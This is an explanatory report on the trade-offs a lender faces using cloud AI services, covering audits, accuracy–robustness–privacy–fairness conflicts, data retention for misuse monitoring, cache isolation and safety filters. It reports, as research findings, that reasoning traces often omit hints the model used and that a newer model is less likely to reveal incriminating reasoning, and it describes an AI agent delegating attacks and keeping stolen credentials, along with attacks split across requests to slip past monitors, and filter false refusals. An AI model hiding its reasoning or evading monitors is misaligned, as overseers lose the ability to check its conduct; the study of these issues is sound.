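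Many cloud contracts offer only a credit against future fees. The lender pays about $14 a month in input tokens for its 10,000 applications, so even a full refund would be worth almost nothing, while re-examining two days' applications at $10 each would cost about $9,500. A provider that earns $14 a month is unlikely to accept that liability, so a small customer may have to settle for the right to have the old version restored or to leave.

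### Can the lender rely on a certificate?

The argument for relying on a certified service is that an independent expert examined it against a recognised standard and found it satisfactory, so the lender can safely use it. That argument depends on several premises, any of which can be false.

The audit has to cover what the lender uses. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) explains that an audit may cover the servers, the customers' terminals, other hardware or the organisation's handling of information, depending on its objective. A provider may therefore have a clean report on its data centre that leaves out the model endpoint. The word "certificate" can also mislead. KPMG offers help in obtaining "AIC4 certification", but the BSI says that no procedure exists for certifying compliance with AIC4. A provider can get an audit report instead, and the customer service platform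 behind Cognigy's *Explainable AI* more accurately calls itself "AIC4-audited".

The findings also have to be current. The GLM-5.3 leak lasted 14 days, so an inspection on one random day of the year would have had about a 4% chance of falling within it. A Type 2 report covers a longer period but describes the past, whereas attestation can identify the software running now.

Auditors check samples, which may miss the faulty cases. If 2% of a provider's former employees kept their access and the auditor checks 25 former employees at random, there is about a 60% chance that the sample includes nobody who kept access.

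The auditor needs access to the relevant evidence, which may not exist. The three inference providers where Dragos detected theft didn't know about the attackers, so their incident records could have shown no incidents. Cloudflare's release tests for GLM-5.3 had passed, so an auditor who read only the results would have seen no problem. The BSI doesn't choose the auditors or review their reports, so the customer also has to judge whether the auditor was competent and independent.

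Finally, the audited company has to be the one that handles the data. A report can leave out subcontractors on the assumption that they have suitable controls. An audit of Novita, for example, would not have covered MiniMax, which received some customer requests by mistake.

If each of these five premises independently had a 90% chance of holding, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

Auditors can reply to this criticism that their reports state their scope, period and exceptions, and offer reasonable assurance rather than a guarantee. The BSI itself warns that a report does not show that a service is robust or unbiased enough for a particular use. If a premise fails, the report is weaker evidence, but the service is not necessarily unsafe. Auditors can also inspect access lists, settings and staff procedures that no customer could discover by sending prompts, and one audit can serve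 thousands of customers who could never each send their own inspectors. The Cloud Security Alliance also calls for new assessments every year and after significant changes.

Audits are a good reason to prefer one provider over another, but they don't guarantee that its controls are sound. If 70% of providers have sound access controls, and an audit passes 95% of those and 40% of the rest, a clean report raises the probability that a provider's controls are sound from 70% to about 85%. About one in seven providers that pass would still have faulty controls. A lender that has seen only a logo on a website doesn't have even this much assurance. It should ask for the full report, check whether it covers the endpoint and the subcontractors, and read the exceptions before the auditor's overall opinion.

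## Conflicts that arise in training: accuracy, robustness, privacy and fairness

A provider that passes every audit may still be unable to offer a model as accurate, robust, private and fair as the lender would like, because training that improves one of these properties can make another worse. A conflict is unavoidable if, under stated assumptions, no model can have both properties, however much data its developer collects. The conflict between measures of group fairness is unavoidable when base rates differ between groups. A conflict is reducible if developers can lessen it with more data, computing or money, and avoidable if a better design removes it with few drawbacks. The same pair of properties can fall into different categories for photographs and for loans.

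Private training adds noise that limits what the model can learn from each record, but training on more records can make up for the lost accuracy. Accuracy and fairness often conflict less than people expect. Vidal and Ferry point out that when many models are about equally accurate, a developer can choose a fairer one without giving up accuracy. The developer should check the choice on fresh data, because the model with the smallest fairness gap out of 100 candidates may have ranked first by chance.

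### Robustness and accuracy

The usual way to make a model robust is adversarial training. At each step, the training program searches for the allowed change to each input that most increases the model's error, then updates the weights using the changed inputs. This slows training and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case in which that loss is unavoidable. In the lender's terms, let y be +1 if an applicant would repay and −1 if they would default, with both equally likely. The model receives one reliable feature, which equals y for 95% of applicants, and 10,000 weak features, such as details of wording. Each weak feature is a random number with mean 0.03·y and standard deviation 1, so on its own it has the right sign only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean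 but a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose an attacker can shift every feature by 0.06. This can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03·y to −0.03·y, so their average is wrong 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so such a small shift can't change its sign.

If p is the share of applicants for whom the reliable feature is right, any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 1 − δ satisfies

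robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ:

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The 19% comes from what the classifier does when the two kinds of feature disagree. The reliable feature is wrong for 5% of applicants, but a classifier with 99% accuracy gets only 1% wrong, so it must side with the weak features in at least four out of five disagreements. The attack creates a disagreement for the other 95% of applicants, and the classifier sides with the reliable feature for at most a fifth of them, which gives at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%.

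More data would not overcome this limit, because it holds even for a classifier that uses the exact probabilities. But it applies only if the attacker can shift the weak features far enough to make one class look like the other.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that attackers in the standard tests on photographs can't do this. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and cars, the two closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart. The usual attack may change each value by at most 0.031. An altered cat picture is therefore within 0.031 of the cat class and at least 0.181 from every other class, so a classifier that picks the nearest class always labels it correctly.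 In all four collections they measured, the separation was at least three times the usual attack limit, apart from a handful of duplicate or noisy images.

This proves that an accurate and robust classifier exists for such data, but not that anyone can train it, because nobody knows where all possible pictures of cats lie. Yang and colleagues blame the training methods. After adversarial training, their network correctly classified 99.8% of its CIFAR-10 training images but only 83.5% of new ones, compared with 93.8% after ordinary training. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce memorisation. On photographs of house numbers, this raised one robust method's ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%.

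Extra data helps too. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used image generators to supply up to 50 million artificial training pictures, and also trained classifiers with the generators' internal representations of images. The representations improved both kinds of accuracy. A larger model can help even without more data, at least against accidental damage such as blur. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), one image model failed on 33.3% of damaged photographs, and a larger one trained on the same collection failed on 22.0%.

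Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust image models with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model for each collection of photographs:

| Collection | Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.031 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.016 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

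Some of the gap between robust models and the best ordinary models comes from differences in design. On ImageNet, robust models trail the best ordinary model by 17.9 points on average, but trail ordinary models of the same design by only 8.5. The newest robust model in the comparison dates from 2024, so current methods may do better. The average ordinary accuracy of robust ImageNet models had already risen from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. The conflict between accuracy and robustness therefore looks solvable for photographs, though nobody has fully solved it yet.

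Yang's argument doesn't apply to loans, because the distance between the classes can be zero. Two applicants can submit identical forms, and one may later fall ill and default. If the most informative parts of the form are ones applicants can rewrite, a model that uses them has to give up some robustness. The lender can sometimes avoid this loss by limiting what applicants can change, for example by having a bank confirm each income.

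*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that developers can resolve the conflict by training models on causes instead of correlations. Income, for instance, helps people repay, while a fluent writing style may only have correlated with repayment in the past. A model built on causes should perform better when conditions change. But it still loses accuracy on the old data wherever the correlation was informative, so the proposal mainly shifts the goal from accuracy on old data to accuracy under new conditions. Training on causes also doesn't stop deliberate fraud, because an applicant can lie about a cause such as income.

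### Robustness and fairness

Adversarial training doesn't help all classes equally. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without it. Without it, the attack succeeded on every picture. The table shows the share of pictures that the network classified correctly:

| Class | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
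|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |

Cats lost the most accuracy on ordinary pictures and gained the least robustness, although the training data had equal numbers of each class. Xu and colleagues explain this with two classes, one of which varies more than the other. Suppose a network scores cars around −2, with a standard deviation of 1, and cats around +2, with a standard deviation of 2. The boundary with the fewest errors is at −0.34, which mislabels 4.9% of cars and 12.1% of cats.

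If an attacker can move any score by 1, that boundary mislabels about a quarter of each class. Under the same attack, a boundary at +0.24 correctly labels another 15% of the cars, whose scores lie close together, and loses only 10% of the cats, so adversarial training moves the boundary there. Without an attack, the new boundary mislabels 1.3% of cars and 18.9% of cats.

The researchers reduced the gap by giving more weight to classes on which the model performed poorly and training them against larger changes to the images. On CIFAR-10, the worst class gained 7 points of ordinary accuracy and 13 points of robust accuracy, while average ordinary accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On the photographs of house numbers, average ordinary accuracy also rose. This suggests that the conflict is manageable, although *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still described the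 fairness of such models as unsatisfactory after several more attempts to improve it.

These results are weak evidence about fairness between people, because they compare the classes a model predicts, such as "cat", rather than groups of people, such as applicants from one district. The lender's classes are "would repay" and "would default", and a gap between those doesn't show whether the model treats northerners worse than southerners. A network also has to separate cats from dogs, so moving the boundary to help one class hurts the other, but a lender's model doesn't have to tell districts apart. The same mechanism could still harm a district if its reliable borrowers had more varied jobs and incomes. Xu and colleagues suggest that robust face recognition might protect ethnic groups unequally, but didn't test this. A proper test needs records of people, such as the COMPAS data that *To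 be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) uses.

### Privacy and fairness

The evidence on private training does include groups of people. The usual method works with gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers showing how to change the weights to reduce the model's error on that example, and it tends to be long when the error is large. In each step, the method:

1. computes the gradient of every example in a small batch,
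2. shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, which researchers call clipping, and
3. adds the gradients together with random noise, and updates the weights.

Clipping and noise both reduce accuracy most for small groups. A model makes larger errors on kinds of examples it has rarely seen, so clipping removes more of their gradients. Each batch also contains fewer of these examples to outweigh the noise.

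*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) measures how differentially private training affects a rare class of handwritten digits. The experiment cut the number of eights in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and kept about 6,000 of each other digit. On average, a batch of 256 then held about 2.3 eights and 28 twos. Because each example's gradient was limited to a length of 1, the eights' gradients added up to at most about 2.3 and the twos' to about 28, while the noise in any one direction had a standard deviation of 0.8. At best, the signal was 35 times the noise for the twos but only about three times the noise for the eights.

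Ordinary training reached 99% accuracy on twos and 97% on eights. Private training with ε = 6.2 reached 98% on twos but only 77% on eights. With clipping alone or noise alone, accuracy on eights was 93%, so most of the drop came from combining them. Training for longer didn't close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but weakened the privacy guarantee.

The same study trained a model to judge whether tweets were positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Private training reduced accuracy far more for the African-American English tweets. It also widened the accuracy gap between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned faces in a model that classified people's sex. Group size was not the only factor, however. In a test on photographs of animals and plants, the private model still recognised reptiles well, although they were a fairly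 small class.

When a group is very small and privacy is strong, the conflict is unavoidable. If a group has k records, the privacy guarantee limits their combined influence to a factor of e^(kε), ignoring δ. Suppose ε = 0.1 and only five past borrowers were fishermen. If training without them had a 10% chance of producing a model that judges fishermen well, including them can raise that chance to at most 10% × e^0.5, or about 16%. With 500 fishermen, the formula sets no practical limit, so the lender can ease the conflict by collecting more records.

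Copying the small group's existing records is not a substitute, because each copy raises ε for the people in that group and so weakens their privacy guarantee.

Other researchers have tried to repair the method itself. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) aims to prevent the unequal loss between groups. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) describes a measure of this inequality, proposed by Esipova and colleagues, that subtracts the private model's average accuracy from the ordinary model's for each group and compares the results. In the digit experiment, the loss is 20 points for eights and 1 point for twos, a gap of 19. Esipova and colleagues traced much of the problem to clipping, which shortens some gradients more than others and so changes the direction of their sum. Their repair tries to preserve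 that direction. The conflict is avoidable to the extent that this works, but no repair can remove the limit for five fishermen.

### Robustness and privacy

Song and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial training can make membership inference easier. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites that finding but treats the relationship between robustness and privacy as an open question, because other studies suggest that the two can reinforce each other.

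The experiments of Yang and colleagues suggest one reason for Song's result. Their adversarially trained network withstood the attack on 93.5% of its training images but only 43.5% of new ones. Someone who wanted to know whether a picture was in the training data could attack it and guess "yes" if the network held firm. If half of the pictures tested were in the data, the guess would be right with probability

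50% + (93.5% − 43.5%)/2 = 75%

The attacker could guess that a picture was in the training set whenever the ordinarily trained network classified it correctly. That network correctly classified 100% of its training images and 93.8% of new ones, so the guess would be right only 53% of the time.

By this measure, part of the conflict is avoidable. When Yang and colleagues added dropout to another robust training method on CIFAR-10, the gap in robust accuracy between training images and new ones shrank from 42.7 to 26.5 percentage points. The same guess would then be right 63% of the time instead of 71%. Robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, and ordinary accuracy stayed about the same.

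Hsu and colleagues examine a different conflict, which arises when a developer keeps many models that are about equally accurate. If an attacker learns to fool one, the developer can switch to another that relies on different features. On the COMPAS data, more varied collections of small decision trees withstood attacks better. But each tree reveals something different about the training records, so an attacker who saw the whole collection could reconstruct those records more accurately. A cloud provider can reduce this risk by keeping spare models secret until it needs them, although an attacker who repeatedly forces a switch will eventually see several.

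### Combining defences

A developer who wants several properties at once has to combine defences, but most studies have tested no more than two together. Sharma and colleagues built Landseer, a program that tests larger combinations automatically. Of the 35 published defences they collected, 11 had no public code and others failed to run or needed a different kind of data. They tested the remaining 11 in more than 700 combinations, all on ResNet-20, a small image network, with the CIFAR-10 dataset. They looked for cases in which adding a defence changed accuracy or another defence's score by more than 2%, and classed changes above 5% as severe.

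Of 15 pairs of techniques that earlier work had covered, eight conflicted. Landseer's results matched those of at least one earlier study on 13 of the 15. Adversarial training, for example, conflicted with differential privacy. It also conflicted with watermarking because it tends to suppress the hidden responses that a developer trains into a model to prove ownership.

The stage at which a developer applied a defence also mattered. Cleaning a trained model of hidden malicious behaviour conflicted with adversarial training, but removing suspicious examples from the data before adversarial training strongly improved the scores of both defences. Developers can therefore avoid such conflicts by applying a defence at a different stage. Removing suspicious examples before adding a watermark also worked better than removing them afterwards, but only when the developer used a third defence, such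 as adversarial training.

Some of the smaller conflicts may be noise. When Sharma and colleagues checked whether published defences worked as claimed, they accepted differences of up to 3% as normal variation between runs, yet a change of just over 2% counts as interference. With more than 700 combinations and several scores for each, some changes would count as interference by chance. The results tables also include no fairness defence, so the lender can't use them to judge whether protecting privacy or robustness would harm one of its districts.

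*SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, a 2024 survey by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, examines how a defence affects risks it isn't meant to address, whereas Landseer tests whether defences damage one another. Song's finding is an example of such a side effect, because adversarial training can expose training records even if the developer uses no privacy defence. Duddu and colleagues suspect that overfitting and memorisation cause many of these side effects, which fits the effect of dropout in Yang's experiments. In later work, Duddu's team tried to predict conflicts between pairs of defences without running them. The team predicted no conflict between adversarial training and cleaning a trained model, but its experiments found one.

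### From small models to large ones

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those that cloud providers sell:

| Pair | Kind of conflict | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | Payable for photographs, unavoidable where attackers control the informative features | Image networks |
| Accuracy and privacy | Payable | Language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters |
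| Accuracy and fairness | Often avoidable | Mostly small models |
| Robustness and fairness between classes | Payable | Small image networks |
| Privacy and fairness | Unavoidable for tiny groups with strong privacy, otherwise payable | Image and text models with up to 27 million parameters |
| Robustness and privacy | Partly avoidable | Small image networks and decision trees |

The arithmetic behind the unavoidable conflicts applies to models of any size, but the measured losses depend on size and may be smaller or larger in a language model with a trillion parameters. Attacks on language models also differ, because an attacker can add whole sentences instead of changing each pixel slightly.

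Comparing successive commercial models can't show whether these requirements conflict. GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol and handles difficult office tasks more safely, but OpenAI may have used more data and computing as well as better defences. To isolate a conflict, a developer has to train the same model with and without the defence. Tests of private training on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model did this, but they reported only average scores.

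A lender that fine-tunes a model on its own past loans can train one version with differential privacy and one without, then compare their false positive rates in each district. In a small district, the lender may have too few reliable borrowers to detect even a doubling of the rate.

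## Conflicts that arise in running the service

Some conflicts remain after training. While the service runs, the provider has to decide how long to keep the lender's applications, how much memory customers share, what to reveal besides the model's answers, and which requests to block. The lender has to decide whether to collect sensitive facts about its applicants to check that it treats them fairly.

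### Misuse monitoring and privacy

An attacker can split a cyberattack into several requests that can each look like ordinary research, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* explains. Suppose an attack takes five requests, and an ordinary account has a one-in-ten chance of sending each one. If those chances are independent, only one ordinary account in 100,000 sends all five, so the combination is suspicious even though no single request is. The real share is higher because security researchers ask related questions. A monitor can notice the combination only if someone has kept the first four requests when the fifth arrives.

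*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The case illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how much stored logs help.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and answers for its most capable models to be stored for at least 30 days, even for business customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models as versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The rule adds risk for the lender because a thief who broke into a 30-day log could take a month's 10,000 applications at once. With ZDR, the thief would have to stay in the system and copy new applications as they arrived.

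The table compares the main providers' rules, based on Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the data guides of OpenAI and Microsoft, AWS's *Data retention*, and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Microsoft's 30-day figure is older and comes from an employee's answer to a customer in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025).

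| Service | Most models | Models with stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Deletes within 30 days, but can keep flagged content for 2 years; ZDR by agreement | Fable and Mythos: at least 30 days; ZDR only with express permission |
| OpenAI | Keeps abuse logs for up to 30 days; ZDR by approval | Can withdraw ZDR for chosen models and customers after written notice |
| Google's own models | Can keep suspicious prompts for up to 90 days; customers with a master agreement are exempt by default | Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive): up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment |
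| Claude and GPT models on Google Cloud | Older models fall outside the stricter rule | All Fable and GPT Astra models, among others: up to 30 days; ZDR only with approval |
| Amazon Bedrock | Depends on the model; Claude Opus 4.8 allows ZDR | Fable 5 and 5.1: up to 30 days, with possible review by Amazon staff |
| Microsoft | Up to 30 days; approved customers can turn storage off | Fable: Anthropic's 30-day rule |

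Even ZDR has exceptions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that under a ZDR agreement, the company may keep flagged text for up to two years. The company also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI's prompt caching may leave encrypted keys and values on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours.

The companies' documents sometimes conflict. Google Cloud tells customers that they must share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment. A lender that has to tell applicants who holds their data should get the answer in writing.

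The best available compromise is to store the text with the customer. Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November 2026 and works in four steps:

1. The customer keeps prompts and answers in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys.
2. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic and look for patterns, such as signs of a stolen password.
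3. If they find one, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers.
4. The customer's own security team investigates, and nobody at Anthropic reads the text.

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, more than 100 customers helped design the safeguards. Anthropic doesn't charge for them, but customers pay their cloud providers for storage and data transfer.

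OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August, when Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company receives each alert's category and severity, but not the text that triggered it.

Anthropic's design works well against a stolen key or an agent that exceeds its instructions. If the customer is the attacker, however, an alert to the customer only warns the attacker, and Anthropic has to rely on its other safeguards. OpenAI can act on its own signal, but without the text it can't easily tell an attack from a false alarm unless the customer chooses to share more. In both designs, customers have to trust the monitoring software. MiniMax's monitoring, for example, opened customers' private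 links.

Part of this conflict is unavoidable, because a request cannot be connected with a later one unless someone keeps some trace of it. The service can be designed so that the customer keeps the trace, which makes it possible to resolve the rest of the conflict, but this requires storage fees and staff time to investigate alerts.

### Speed and isolation

Sharing memory among customers saves money. Cloudflare stores the KV cache of Kimi K2.6 in 8 bits instead of 16 on its decode machines, which doubles the text that fits in memory from about 686,000 tokens to 1.37 million. In its tests, the machines could then handle 64 requests at once instead of 32, at about 30% lower cost per token. But more customers' text is now in the same memory, and Cloudflare notes that at its volume even a one-in-a-billion mistake would occur regularly.

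To catch such mistakes, Cloudflare gives each page of the cache a tag that changes whenever the engine reassigns the page. Before decoding, the server compares the tags with those it recorded for the request, and aborts the request if they differ. In tests with up to eight simultaneous requests, this reduced throughput by 0.4% to 0.8% and raised 95th-percentile latency by a similar amount. The check would probably not have caught the GLM-5.3 leak, because those pages belonged to the request but held old data.

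Clearing pages, which would have stopped that leak, should also take little time. An H100 can write roughly three terabytes per second to its memory, so clearing the 150 megabytes of one loan application would take about 0.05 milliseconds. Clearing competes with the model for access to memory, but based on this estimate, this part of the conflict seems avoidable.

Separate prompt caches cost more. Let s be the share of requests that match only text cached by another customer. Separation makes those requests slow, so the average delay rises by

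s · (T_miss − T_hit)

obormot measured the two times on a rented GPU with a small model and a prompt of 619 tokens. The first token took 69 milliseconds with a cache hit and 120 without. If s were 10%, separation would add about 5 milliseconds to the average.

The performance lost by separating caches depends on s. Many customers may use the same coding tool, whose long instructions begin every prompt, and they would lose a lot. Kexin Chu and colleagues (2025) proposed sharing only text that a detector classes as harmless, and in the best case their system reached 2.66 times the throughput of complete separation. The lender wrote its own instruction, so its s is close to zero and it would lose almost nothing. Because the customers with the most private prompts lose the least, a provider can separate caches by default and share only the text that customers have marked as public, as obormot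 suggests.

### Openness and theft

Customers can check a model's decisions more closely if they see its probabilities or the reasoning it writes before answering. But others can use the same information to imitate the model, and providers have withdrawn much of it. In September 2024 OpenAI showed customers only a summary of the reasoning from o1, its first reasoning model, citing competitive advantage as one motive. Google and Anthropic replaced raw reasoning with summaries in 2025. OpenAI and Google had already restricted the score options that let researchers recover a model's last layer.

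Auditors lost precision. Suppose the lender wants to know how close a borderline application is to a different decision. If the service returns probabilities, one request might show that the model flags this application 30% of the time. If it returns only "flag" or "pass", estimating that figure to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes

n = 1.96² · 0.3 · 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 323 requests

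At GLM-5.3's price, checking 500 borderline applications this way would cost about $226 in input tokens instead of 70 cents.

The loss of visible reasoning is harder to assess, because that reasoning was never a complete record of how a model reached its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints in test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Those models are old, but the problem may be growing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A lender that searched the reasoning for mentions of an applicant's district would have found some unfair decisions and missed others.

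Copiers lost something too, but according to Anthropic they adapted by asking Claude to write out its reasoning in the answer.

A provider can compromise by rounding the scores it gives everyone. If the lender's small scoring model rounded its probabilities to the nearest five percentage points, the broker who solved for its weights with three queries would calculate −0.29 for income instead of −0.5. Honest customers could still rank applications, although a broker could average out the error with more queries. Auditors who need exact scores or raw reasoning can get them under contract, as the assessors working with OpenAI do.

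When users are anonymous, the conflict between allowing audits and preventing model copying is unavoidable, because any access a provider offers to auditors is also available to someone who wants to copy the model. Identity checks and contracts make the conflict manageable, but they favour large, recognised auditors over a small lender that wants to test its own model.

### Filters and legitimate users

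When abuse is rare, most of the requests that a filter flags are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious and the filter catches 99% of those. The table shows what happens in a million requests at three false alarm rates:

| False alarm rate | Malicious requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.38% | 99 | 3,800 | 2.5% |
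| 0.05% | 99 | 500 | 17% |

The two lower rates come from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested the first version on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. With the classifiers, the model refused about 19 more conversations (0.38% of the total) than it did alone, and used 23.7% more computing power.

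*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on live traffic for a two-stage system. The first stage applies a simple formula to numbers that the model has already calculated while answering, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a classifier that needs more computation. The system uses a fortieth of the computation needed to run a full classifier on every exchange. However, attacks that the first stage misses never reach the second. If each stage catches 99% of the attacks that reach it, the two together catch 98%.

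The comparison is rough because the two refusal rates come from different traffic and some of the refusals may have been correct. Still, the improvement is large enough to show that providers can resolve much of this conflict with more resources. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra also handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. The company monitors all of Astra's tool use for customers, at what it calls a "significant compute cost".

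False alarms affect some groups of users more than others. Maarten Sap and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African-American English offensive as other tweets. Part of the cause was how people had labelled the training examples. Annotators marked fewer such tweets as offensive when the researchers told them about the dialect. Victoria Li, Yida Chen and Naomi Saphra (2024) gave GPT-3.5 invented biographies of its users and found that it refused requests for censored or illegal information more often when the user was described as young, female or Asian-American.

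Both studies tested systems that are now old, and neither measured Anthropic's classifiers. Anyone can repeat the test on a current filter by sending harmless requests in several dialects. A lower false alarm rate also limits the damage, even if the filter still flags one group twice as often as another. Among 10,000 applications from each group, rates of 2% and 1% would wrongly flag 100 more applications from the first group, while rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would wrongly flag 5 more.

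Filters also affect privacy, because several providers keep flagged text longer than other text. At a 1% false alarm rate, 99 of every 100 flagged requests would be harmless, and speakers of a dialect that the filter wrongly flags more often would lose more privacy than others.

Any filter that uses only the text of a request will raise some false alarms, because a security engineer and a burglar can type the same question about the same lock. The provider can distinguish them by checking who the customer is, but legitimate users then have to prove their identity.

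### Fairness audits and data protection

To compare error rates between ethnic groups, someone has to know or estimate each applicant's ethnicity. EU data protection law normally prohibits companies from processing data on ethnicity, health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other traits. The prohibition doesn't cover sex, age or home district, so the lender can compare those groups under the ordinary rules.

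The EU's AI Act makes an exception that allows the use of sensitive data to find and correct bias. The exception originally covered only developers of high-risk systems, but the 2026 amendment moved it into its own article and extended it to companies that use such systems. A company may use sensitive data only if other data, including artificial or anonymised records, would not be enough. It must restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once it has corrected the bias. The exception permits a bias audit but does not oblige applicants to answer questions about themselves.

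Nobody can measure a gap between groups without knowing or estimating which groups people belong to, so that part of the conflict between fairness and privacy is unavoidable. Methods that avoid asking everyone which group they belong to protect privacy but introduce some error.

One alternative is to infer the trait. The US tax authority doesn't record race, so Hadi Elzayn and colleagues (2023) estimated it from names and addresses. They found that the authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The range is wide because one of their methods tends to underestimate the disparity and the other tends to overestimate it. Even the lower figure is a serious problem, but a range this wide would not help a lender looking for a difference between 10% and 12%.

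If the lender knows how often its guesses are right, it can correct for the mistakes. For two groups of equal size and guesses that are right with probability a in both,

true gap = measured gap / (2a − 1)

A small error in estimating a, the accuracy of the guesses, causes a large error in the result. A measured gap of three points means a true gap of five if a is 0.8, but 7.5 if a is 0.7. Inferring sensitive traits doesn't avoid the law either, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data from which someone can deduce a sensitive trait count as sensitive data.

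If the lender asks for volunteers instead, their answers can hide a gap in error rates between groups. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10% of reliable borrowers in one group. If only 30% of those borrowers answer a survey, compared with 60% of the group's other reliable borrowers, the survey will show a rate of about 5.3%. A group with a true rate of 5%, whose flagged and unflagged borrowers were equally likely to answer, would look almost the same. Asking before the decision prevents this error, but some applicants will still refuse because they fear that the lender will use the answer against them.

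A trusted third party can reduce that fear. Applicants tell the third party their ethnicity under random codes, and the lender sends it their decisions and repayments under the same codes. The third party returns only each group's error rates. Unmatched records drop out, which biases the result if they are more common in one group. The third party may also add noise to protect individuals. With differential privacy at ε = 0.1, the noise in a count is typically about 14 people. In a group of 430 reliable borrowers, that shifts the false positive rate by about three percentage points, enough to hide much of a gap between 10% and 5%. At ε = 1, the shift is only 0.3 points. Because the EU exception prohibits passing sensitive data to other parties, a European lender would probably have to let the third party collect the answers itself.
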